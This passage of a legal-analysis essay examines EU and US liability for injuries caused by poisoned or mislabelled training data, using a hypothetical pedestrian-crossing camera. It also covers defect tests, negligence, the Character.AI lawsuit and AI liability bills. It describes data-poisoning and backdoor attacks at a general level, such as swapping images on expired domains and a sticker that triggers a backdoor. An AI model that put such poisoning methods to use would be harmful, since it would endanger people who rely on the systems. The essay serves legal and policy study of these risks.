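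Poisoning differs slightly from the preamble's example because the attacker creates the weakness as well as exploiting it. The rule still applies, since it covers any case where a defect and another person's act both cause the damage, whatever the order. The maker can try to recover its money from the attacker, but someone who bought an expired domain under a false name will rarely be found, so the maker would usually bear the loss. That is harsh on a careful company, but otherwise the loss would fall on a pedestrian who had no say in the training data.

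This also removes the question of motive, which complicates the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The woman's claim is the same whether the contractor's staff took bribes or were only in a hurry.

### A price, not a duty

The directive does not require the camera maker to keep hashes, screen scraped images or review labels. A maker that does none of this pays nothing under the directive if nobody gets hurt. Similarly, according to the preamble, a maker may be liable for harm caused by a missing security update, but the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates".

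Liability can still change behaviour. Wagner argues that its task is to make manufacturers take the full costs and benefits of safety measures into account. How well this works depends on the expected cost of an accident:

expected cost = probability of an accident × compensation

Suppose an independent review of the data costs €20,000 and a serious injury costs the maker €1 million. If careless labels have a 5% chance of causing one such injury over the cameras' lifetime, the expected cost is:

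0.05 × €1,000,000 = €50,000

A maker that expects the review to catch most of these errors has good reason to pay for it. If the chance of an injury from deliberate poisoning is 0.1%, the expected cost is only:

0.001 × €1,000,000 = €1,000

The figures are invented, but they show why liability encourages makers to prevent common mistakes more than rare attacks. In practice, the incentive is even weaker if victims don't realise that the camera was at fault, or if the maker is too small to pay. A maker may also buy insurance, which spreads the cost over all its customers. Wagner traces the idea of spreading the cost this way to the Californian judge Roger Traynor, whose views influenced the 1985 directive. An insurer could strengthen the incentive by asking for provenance records before it offers cover, although the directive does not require it to.

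### Harms left out and the withdrawn AI directive

The directive leaves out most of the harm that a poisoned model could do without injuring anyone.

| Harm from a poisoned model | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent runs an attacker's program and erases someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The same program erases a company's customer records | No |
| A car accident at the crossing destroys a van used only for deliveries | No |
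| An agent makes a bad purchase and loses its user's money | No, this is pure economic loss |
| A recruitment model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | No, discrimination alone does not count |
| A chatbot reveals private information | No, a privacy breach alone does not count |

Victims of these harms have to rely on contracts, data protection law, equality law or national tort law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 together with the new product liability rules, would have made some of those claims easier. Wagner explains that it contained rules on access to evidence and presumptions of fault and causation for claims under national law, but created no new grounds for liability. He expected it to matter mainly for discrimination, violations of personality rights and pure economic loss.

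The proposal dealt with training data more directly than the directive that was adopted. The breaches it listed as possible grounds for presuming causation included developing a high-risk system with data that did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria. A rejected job applicant who proved such a breach could have used the presumption to link it to the model's decision. Wagner nevertheless saw no good reason for a second directive, arguing that German equality law already provides an effective remedy for discrimination and that personality rights are better left to national law.

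The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability legislation, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain in an interview with Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Kokalari's answer is incomplete for training data, because the AI Act's data quality rules do not yet apply and the Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

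## American tort law and software liability

An American court would judge the injured woman's claim mainly under state law. The United States has no general product liability statute like the EU's directive. Judges made most of the rules, often borrowing from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, points out that summarising the law is difficult when each of the fifty states has its own. The states differ, for example, on the test for a defective design.

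### Three kinds of defect

The Third Restatement, published in 1998, recognises three kinds of product defect.

| Kind | What makes the product defective |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk |

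The test for a manufacturing defect compares what the maker intended with what it produced. The textbook case is one bad unit in a good batch, such as a bottle with a cracked neck, but courts also find a manufacturing defect when a contaminated ingredient spoils a whole production run of food. The crossing cameras are more like the contaminated food, because every unit runs the same weights and fails in the same way.

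On that test, case A is the strongest example of a manufacturing defect. The maker chose a set of images, an intruder changed them, and the resulting model is not the one the maker designed. In case B, the maker built software to collect whatever was on certain web pages, and it did. The woman would do better to argue that relying on an unverified source was a defective design.

Whether Case C involves a manufacturing defect or a design defect depends on the labelling instructions. If the instructions included wheelchair users and the annotators tagged them as background anyway, the labels depart from the maker's specification, and the defect is a manufacturing defect. If the instructions left wheelchair users out, the labels follow the specification, and the defect is a design defect.

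In the podcast *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, said that manufacturing defects and failures to warn don't really apply to software. That is reasonable for code, because each copy normally contains what the programmers wrote. But training a model adds a production step in which the result can depart from the specification.

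### What she would have to prove

To prove a manufacturing defect, the woman would have to show what the maker intended, that the camera departed from it when sold, and that this caused her injury. She would not have to show that the maker was careless or suggest a better product. If the maker had a dataset hash, a written labelling rule or a maximum error rate, she could compare the product with that. A maker that never wrote down what its data should look like is harder to sue on this theory.

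If the training data no longer exists, a court applying the Third Restatement can infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The maker could again reply, however, that no detector is perfect.

To prove a design defect, she would usually need to show a reasonable alternative design. In case B, she could propose that the maker take its own photographs. Her expert would train a second model on such photographs and show that it detects her in the accident footage. Training a second model is affordable for a small pedestrian detector. But the maker could reply that a model trained on fewer scenes would miss more people overall, which would make the alternative less safe.

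Her best alternative design is probably the motion sensor, which is cheap and easy to test. A court could therefore find the camera defective without deciding whether its data was clean. That would help her, but other makers would learn nothing from the ruling about checking data.

Some states do not require proof of an alternative design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's design test and kept a test based on what an ordinary consumer expects, which is closer to the EU's test.

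A failure-to-warn claim would add little, because the maker can't warn of a backdoor it doesn't know about and a pedestrian never sees the city's manual. The claim becomes useful if the maker discovers the backdoor after the sale, because many states then require it to make a reasonable effort to alert customers.

### Negligence

A negligence claim examines the maker's conduct. The woman must prove that the maker owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

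B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is its probability. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose an injury at the crossing costs $2 million. The formula gives different answers for the three cases, using invented but plausible figures.

| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in the chance of an injury | Expected saving | Careless to omit? |
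|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compare hashes before training | $500 | 0.1 percentage points | $2,000 | Yes |
| B: add more filters for scraped images | $50,000 | 0.05 percentage points | $1,000 | No |
| C: have a second firm relabel a sample | $10,000 | 3 percentage points | $60,000 | Yes |

Courts rarely have figures like these, so they look for other evidence of what is reasonable. According to an analysis in Lawfare, they generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary guidance can therefore matter in court. If NIST recommends checking training data for poisoning and a developer of large models never does, a claimant can show the jury the recommendation.

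### Three obstacles

*Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, Alan Butler's article on hacked devices, lists reasons commentators have doubted that product liability can work for insecure software. These include the economic loss rule, the difficulty of proving a design defect in a complex device, and the fact that a criminal usually causes the damage. A threshold question is whether software is a product at all.

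Strict product liability applies to products, and courts may not treat information as a product. This doesn't affect the woman's claim over the camera, which is a physical object, but it could be an obstacle if she sued a company that had sold the maker a labelled dataset. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not strictly liable to readers who relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A labelled dataset resembles a chart more than a book, since training software processes the labels mechanically and nobody reads them for their ideas. No court seems to have decided whether such a dataset is a product.

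**Economic loss.** Tort law generally gives no compensation for purely financial harm. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) notes that developers generally don't have to compensate others for the economic injuries that bad code causes. The rule doesn't affect the woman, who has a bodily injury, but the city could not use tort law to recover the cost of replacing the cameras.

Victims of financial harm must rely on contracts, which software companies write to exclude their own liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that courts refused to enforce similar disclaimers for physical goods but have upheld them for software. The main argument for changing the rule is that customers can rarely negotiate these terms. The main argument for keeping it is that one flaw can spread losses without limit. Another analysis in Lawfare gives the example of grounded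 flights, which can hurt people the software's maker could never have identified. One poisoned base model could likewise harm every company that builds on it.

A defendant can argue that someone else's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. This defence usually fails if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. Researchers have published data-poisoning attacks since at least 2017, so a maker that trains its model on scraped web data could hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

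The order of events also makes the defence a poor fit for poisoning. An intervening cause comes after the defendant's mistake, as when a burglar uses a door that a locksmith left faulty. In case B, the attacker published the pictures first, and the maker then collected them unchecked and sold the camera. The product was already defective when it left the factory. A backdoor gives the maker a better argument, because someone must still bring the sticker to the crossing. Some states would also let a jury assign part of the blame to the absent attacker, which could reduce what the woman receives. EU law does not allow that reduction.

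### What courts have held about AI

The leading decision on whether AI is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the court allowed most of her claims to proceed. It held that the app is a product to the extent that her claims arise from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

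The court relied partly on a Florida case in which a driver's Lyft app had allegedly distracted him and caused a crash. It also acknowledged that courts disagree about social media platforms, which some treat as services. It reasoned that the defendants owed a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. The same reasoning would largely apply to a camera maker.

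The line between defects and ideas is easy to apply to the crossing camera, since a green light expresses no idea. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that learned medical misinformation from poisoned text. Because the harm would come from the chatbot's words, the maker would argue that the claim is about content, while the patient would argue that the defect was training on unfiltered text. The court also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output of the chatbot in its case was protected speech.

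Garcia also sued Google as a component maker. The court said that using technology similar to Google's published work would not be enough to make Google liable. But she alleged that Google had contributed its own models and helped to integrate them, and the court found that this could make it liable. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies a poisoned model and helps a camera maker build on it is easier to hold liable than one that only published a paper describing the method.

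The decision carries limited weight because the court had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might offer false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

A case about a physical product went further in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance and held it liable for about $243 million. The claims concerned the system's design and warnings. Neither case involved poisoned data or wrong labels, and no known American judgment has.

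### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle several of these questions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill treats every AI system as a product, and its definition of "design" includes selecting the training data and training, testing and auditing the system.

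A developer would therefore have to take reasonable care in choosing data. The bill does not mention labels, but a claimant could argue that checking them is part of auditing. To prove a defective design, the claimant would normally have to show that there was a reasonable alternative, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Developers are also strictly liable under a separate provision for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, even if they took all possible care. A claimant would naturally rely on that provision for a backdoor that no test could have found.

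The bill would also count financial loss as harm and void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. These provisions would largely remove the economic loss rule for AI. It is unclear how much companies would gain, because the list of those who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not businesses. A firm that only sells labels or datasets would probably not be a "developer", so liability would again fall on the camera maker.

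Like the EU directive, the bill imposes liability for harm but does not require anyone to check data in advance. It has made little visible progress. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists it only as introduced. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 16 June, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish certain documentation. California has passed a narrower law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a maker there couldn't escape liability by arguing that its model had learned on its own to ignore pedestrians.

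### The 2023 strategy and its safe harbour

Before these bills, the debate concerned software in general. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed to shift liability onto companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software". It called for legislation to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that developed software securely would get a safe harbour from liability. Its conditions would draw on practices such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*.

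Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, described software liability as a subject politicians had long been afraid to touch. Congress has not passed the proposed liability legislation. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the attestation mandate for federal suppliers, and its March 2026 cyber strategy emphasizes lighter compliance burdens. The liability proposals have therefore mostly not taken effect, but they are the most developed American thinking on what makers of insecure software should owe.

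### Dempsey's floor

Dempsey's 2024 paper *Standards for Software Liability* proposes a scheme with three parts. The first is a floor, a list of well-known flaws for which a maker would be liable almost automatically. His examples include default passwords and path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates file names to reach files that should be off limits. For flaws not on the list, courts would apply the design defect test. A maker that had followed robust development practices would have a safe harbour for flaws that were hard to detect.

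Dempsey wants the floor to list features of the product, because a company can follow a process and still ship insecure software. He criticises NIST's framework for letting developers define their own risks and then address only those. A floor based strictly on features is hard to apply to training data, because comparing hashes and reviewing labels are steps in a process, and nobody can see from the finished camera whether the maker took them. Such a floor would need requirements like "detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians" or "does not rely on a model alone to turn the lights green". An inspector could test both, but neither test would reveal a backdoor, although the second requirement would limit what a backdoor could do.

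If the floor could include processes, one good candidate would be checking downloaded data against the publisher's hashes, where the publisher provides them, with some allowance for harmless changes. The check is automatic, and skipping it is hard to defend now that the expired-domain attack is well known. Another good candidate would be an independent audit of a random sample of labels whenever a wrong label could injure someone.

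Not everyone agrees on these two precautions yet. Large datasets have appeared without hashes even after the warnings, and the Chinese annotation standard sets no sample size for functional labels. But both precautions cost little relative to the harm they prevent, and an outsider can verify them. No filter for scraped images meets those conditions yet.

### The defect model and the professional standard

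Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, both at Fordham Law School, would base liability on defects alone. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarises their article as arguing that product liability is a better foundation than negligence for a federal law on software security. A court applying their model would examine the product without having to reconstruct who decided what. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise considers product liability one of the most promising approaches for AI.

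Like the EU directive, the defect model would let the woman show that the camera is unsafe without knowing how the data went wrong. It would also cover mistakes made by the hurried annotators. Musser observes that most reform proposals would not, because they would make developers liable only for vulnerabilities that hackers exploit. The defect model's weakness, as Dempsey points out, is that juries give no reasons. If a jury found the camera unreasonably dangerous, the next maker would still not know how many labels to check.

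Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that most approaches to AI accountability concentrate on the technology and overlook the workers who design, test and maintain it. His focus on these workers directs attention to the engineer who decided to scrape the web and the manager who approved the labelling contract.

A negligence rule could use either of two standards of care. Under the ordinary standard, a jury decides what was reasonable, while the professional standard that applies to doctors is based largely on the profession's own customs. Choi has suggested the professional standard for software developers but, according to Sharma (2025), doubts that it suits AI engineers. Sharma goes further and would create a self-governing profession for AI engineers, because she thinks changing the standard of care alone would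 not reform their habits.

For training data, Choi's doubt seems justified. A Jotwell review of his work quotes his warning that under a professional standard the law would enforce the AI community's "customary practices". Those practices are currently weak. Many developers don't even list their datasets, and one that failed to check scraped images could defend itself by showing that hardly any others check them. The ordinary negligence standard allows a court to find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although radios were not yet customary on tugs. A court could similarly find a developer careless for not checking images against hashes, even if few developers do so.

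### Costs, paperwork and donated data

Lipner's *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024) offers the most detailed criticism of Dempsey's scheme. He argues that many important flaws can't go on a simple list because they arise from countless small coding errors that even the best tools miss. In his view, a floor covering only clearly avoidable flaws would leave software "woefully vulnerable". He also predicts a great many lawsuits in which plaintiffs cite each new flaw as proof that the maker did not deserve the safe harbour. Makers would then spend money on lawyers and defensive records instead of security. In the R Street Institute's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh, the think tank's cybersecurity director, similarly fears that people would exploit a new liability regime for financial gain.

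Lipner's warning about paperwork is weaker for training data, because provenance records are themselves a protection and would be worth keeping even if nobody sued. His point about lawsuits is stronger, because experts can argue about code by reading it, but there is no agreed test for whether a filter was good enough.

He proposed instead to strengthen the federal attestation mandate, which no longer exists, and to make vendors publish their development processes in detail. Customers could then compare how carefully vendors check their labels. But publishing the details of a data filter could backfire, because an attacker who knows exactly what it detects can write poisoned data that passes it.

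In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) answers the general objection that perfect software is impossible. He notes that no restaurant can eliminate every risk of food poisoning, but courts still hold restaurants responsible for some of them and know how to divide blame among suppliers, cooks and others. The comparison suits the camera maker well, because it also combines inputs from suppliers it can't fully inspect.

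Open source is a harder problem. The 2023 strategy would not have held volunteers liable for code they give away, and most writers on software liability agree with that approach. Choi (2025) disagrees in *Tainted Source Code*, comparing donated code with donated food and blood. He points out that under traditional common law, a donor's charity makes no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The federal Good Samaritan food donation law of 1996, for instance, protects people who give food in good faith but not those who are grossly negligent.

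Choi writes about code, but the comparison with food works at least as well for data. Much training data comes from free public collections, and their publishers would probably stop releasing them if every poisoned image could lead to a lawsuit. A rule like the one for food would protect a publisher that didn't know a domain in its list of image links had lapsed, but not one that kept distributing the list without hashes or a warning after researchers reported the problem.

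### What a safe harbour would excuse in case B

Suppose Congress adopted Dempsey's scheme and extended it to training data. The camera maker in case B recorded the source of every image, ran the best filters available and tested the model on independent photographs, but the attacker's faint patterns still got through. The maker would owe nothing, because the safe harbour is meant to excuse hard-to-detect flaws like this one. A maker that had kept no records and run no filters would not qualify for the safe harbour, but the woman would still have to prove that its camera was defective.

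The safe harbour could therefore leave her worse off than she is today. Current law lets her sue over a bodily injury from a physical product, and the maker's careful filtering would not defeat a claim that the camera needed a motion sensor. Dempsey was thinking mainly of lawsuits between businesses, where the customer now bears nearly all the loss and would benefit from any liability. Congress could confine the safe harbour to those cases by limiting it to financial harm.

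To cover injuries too, it could include a fail-safe among the conditions, along with a minimum score for the filters when tested on deliberately planted poisoned data.
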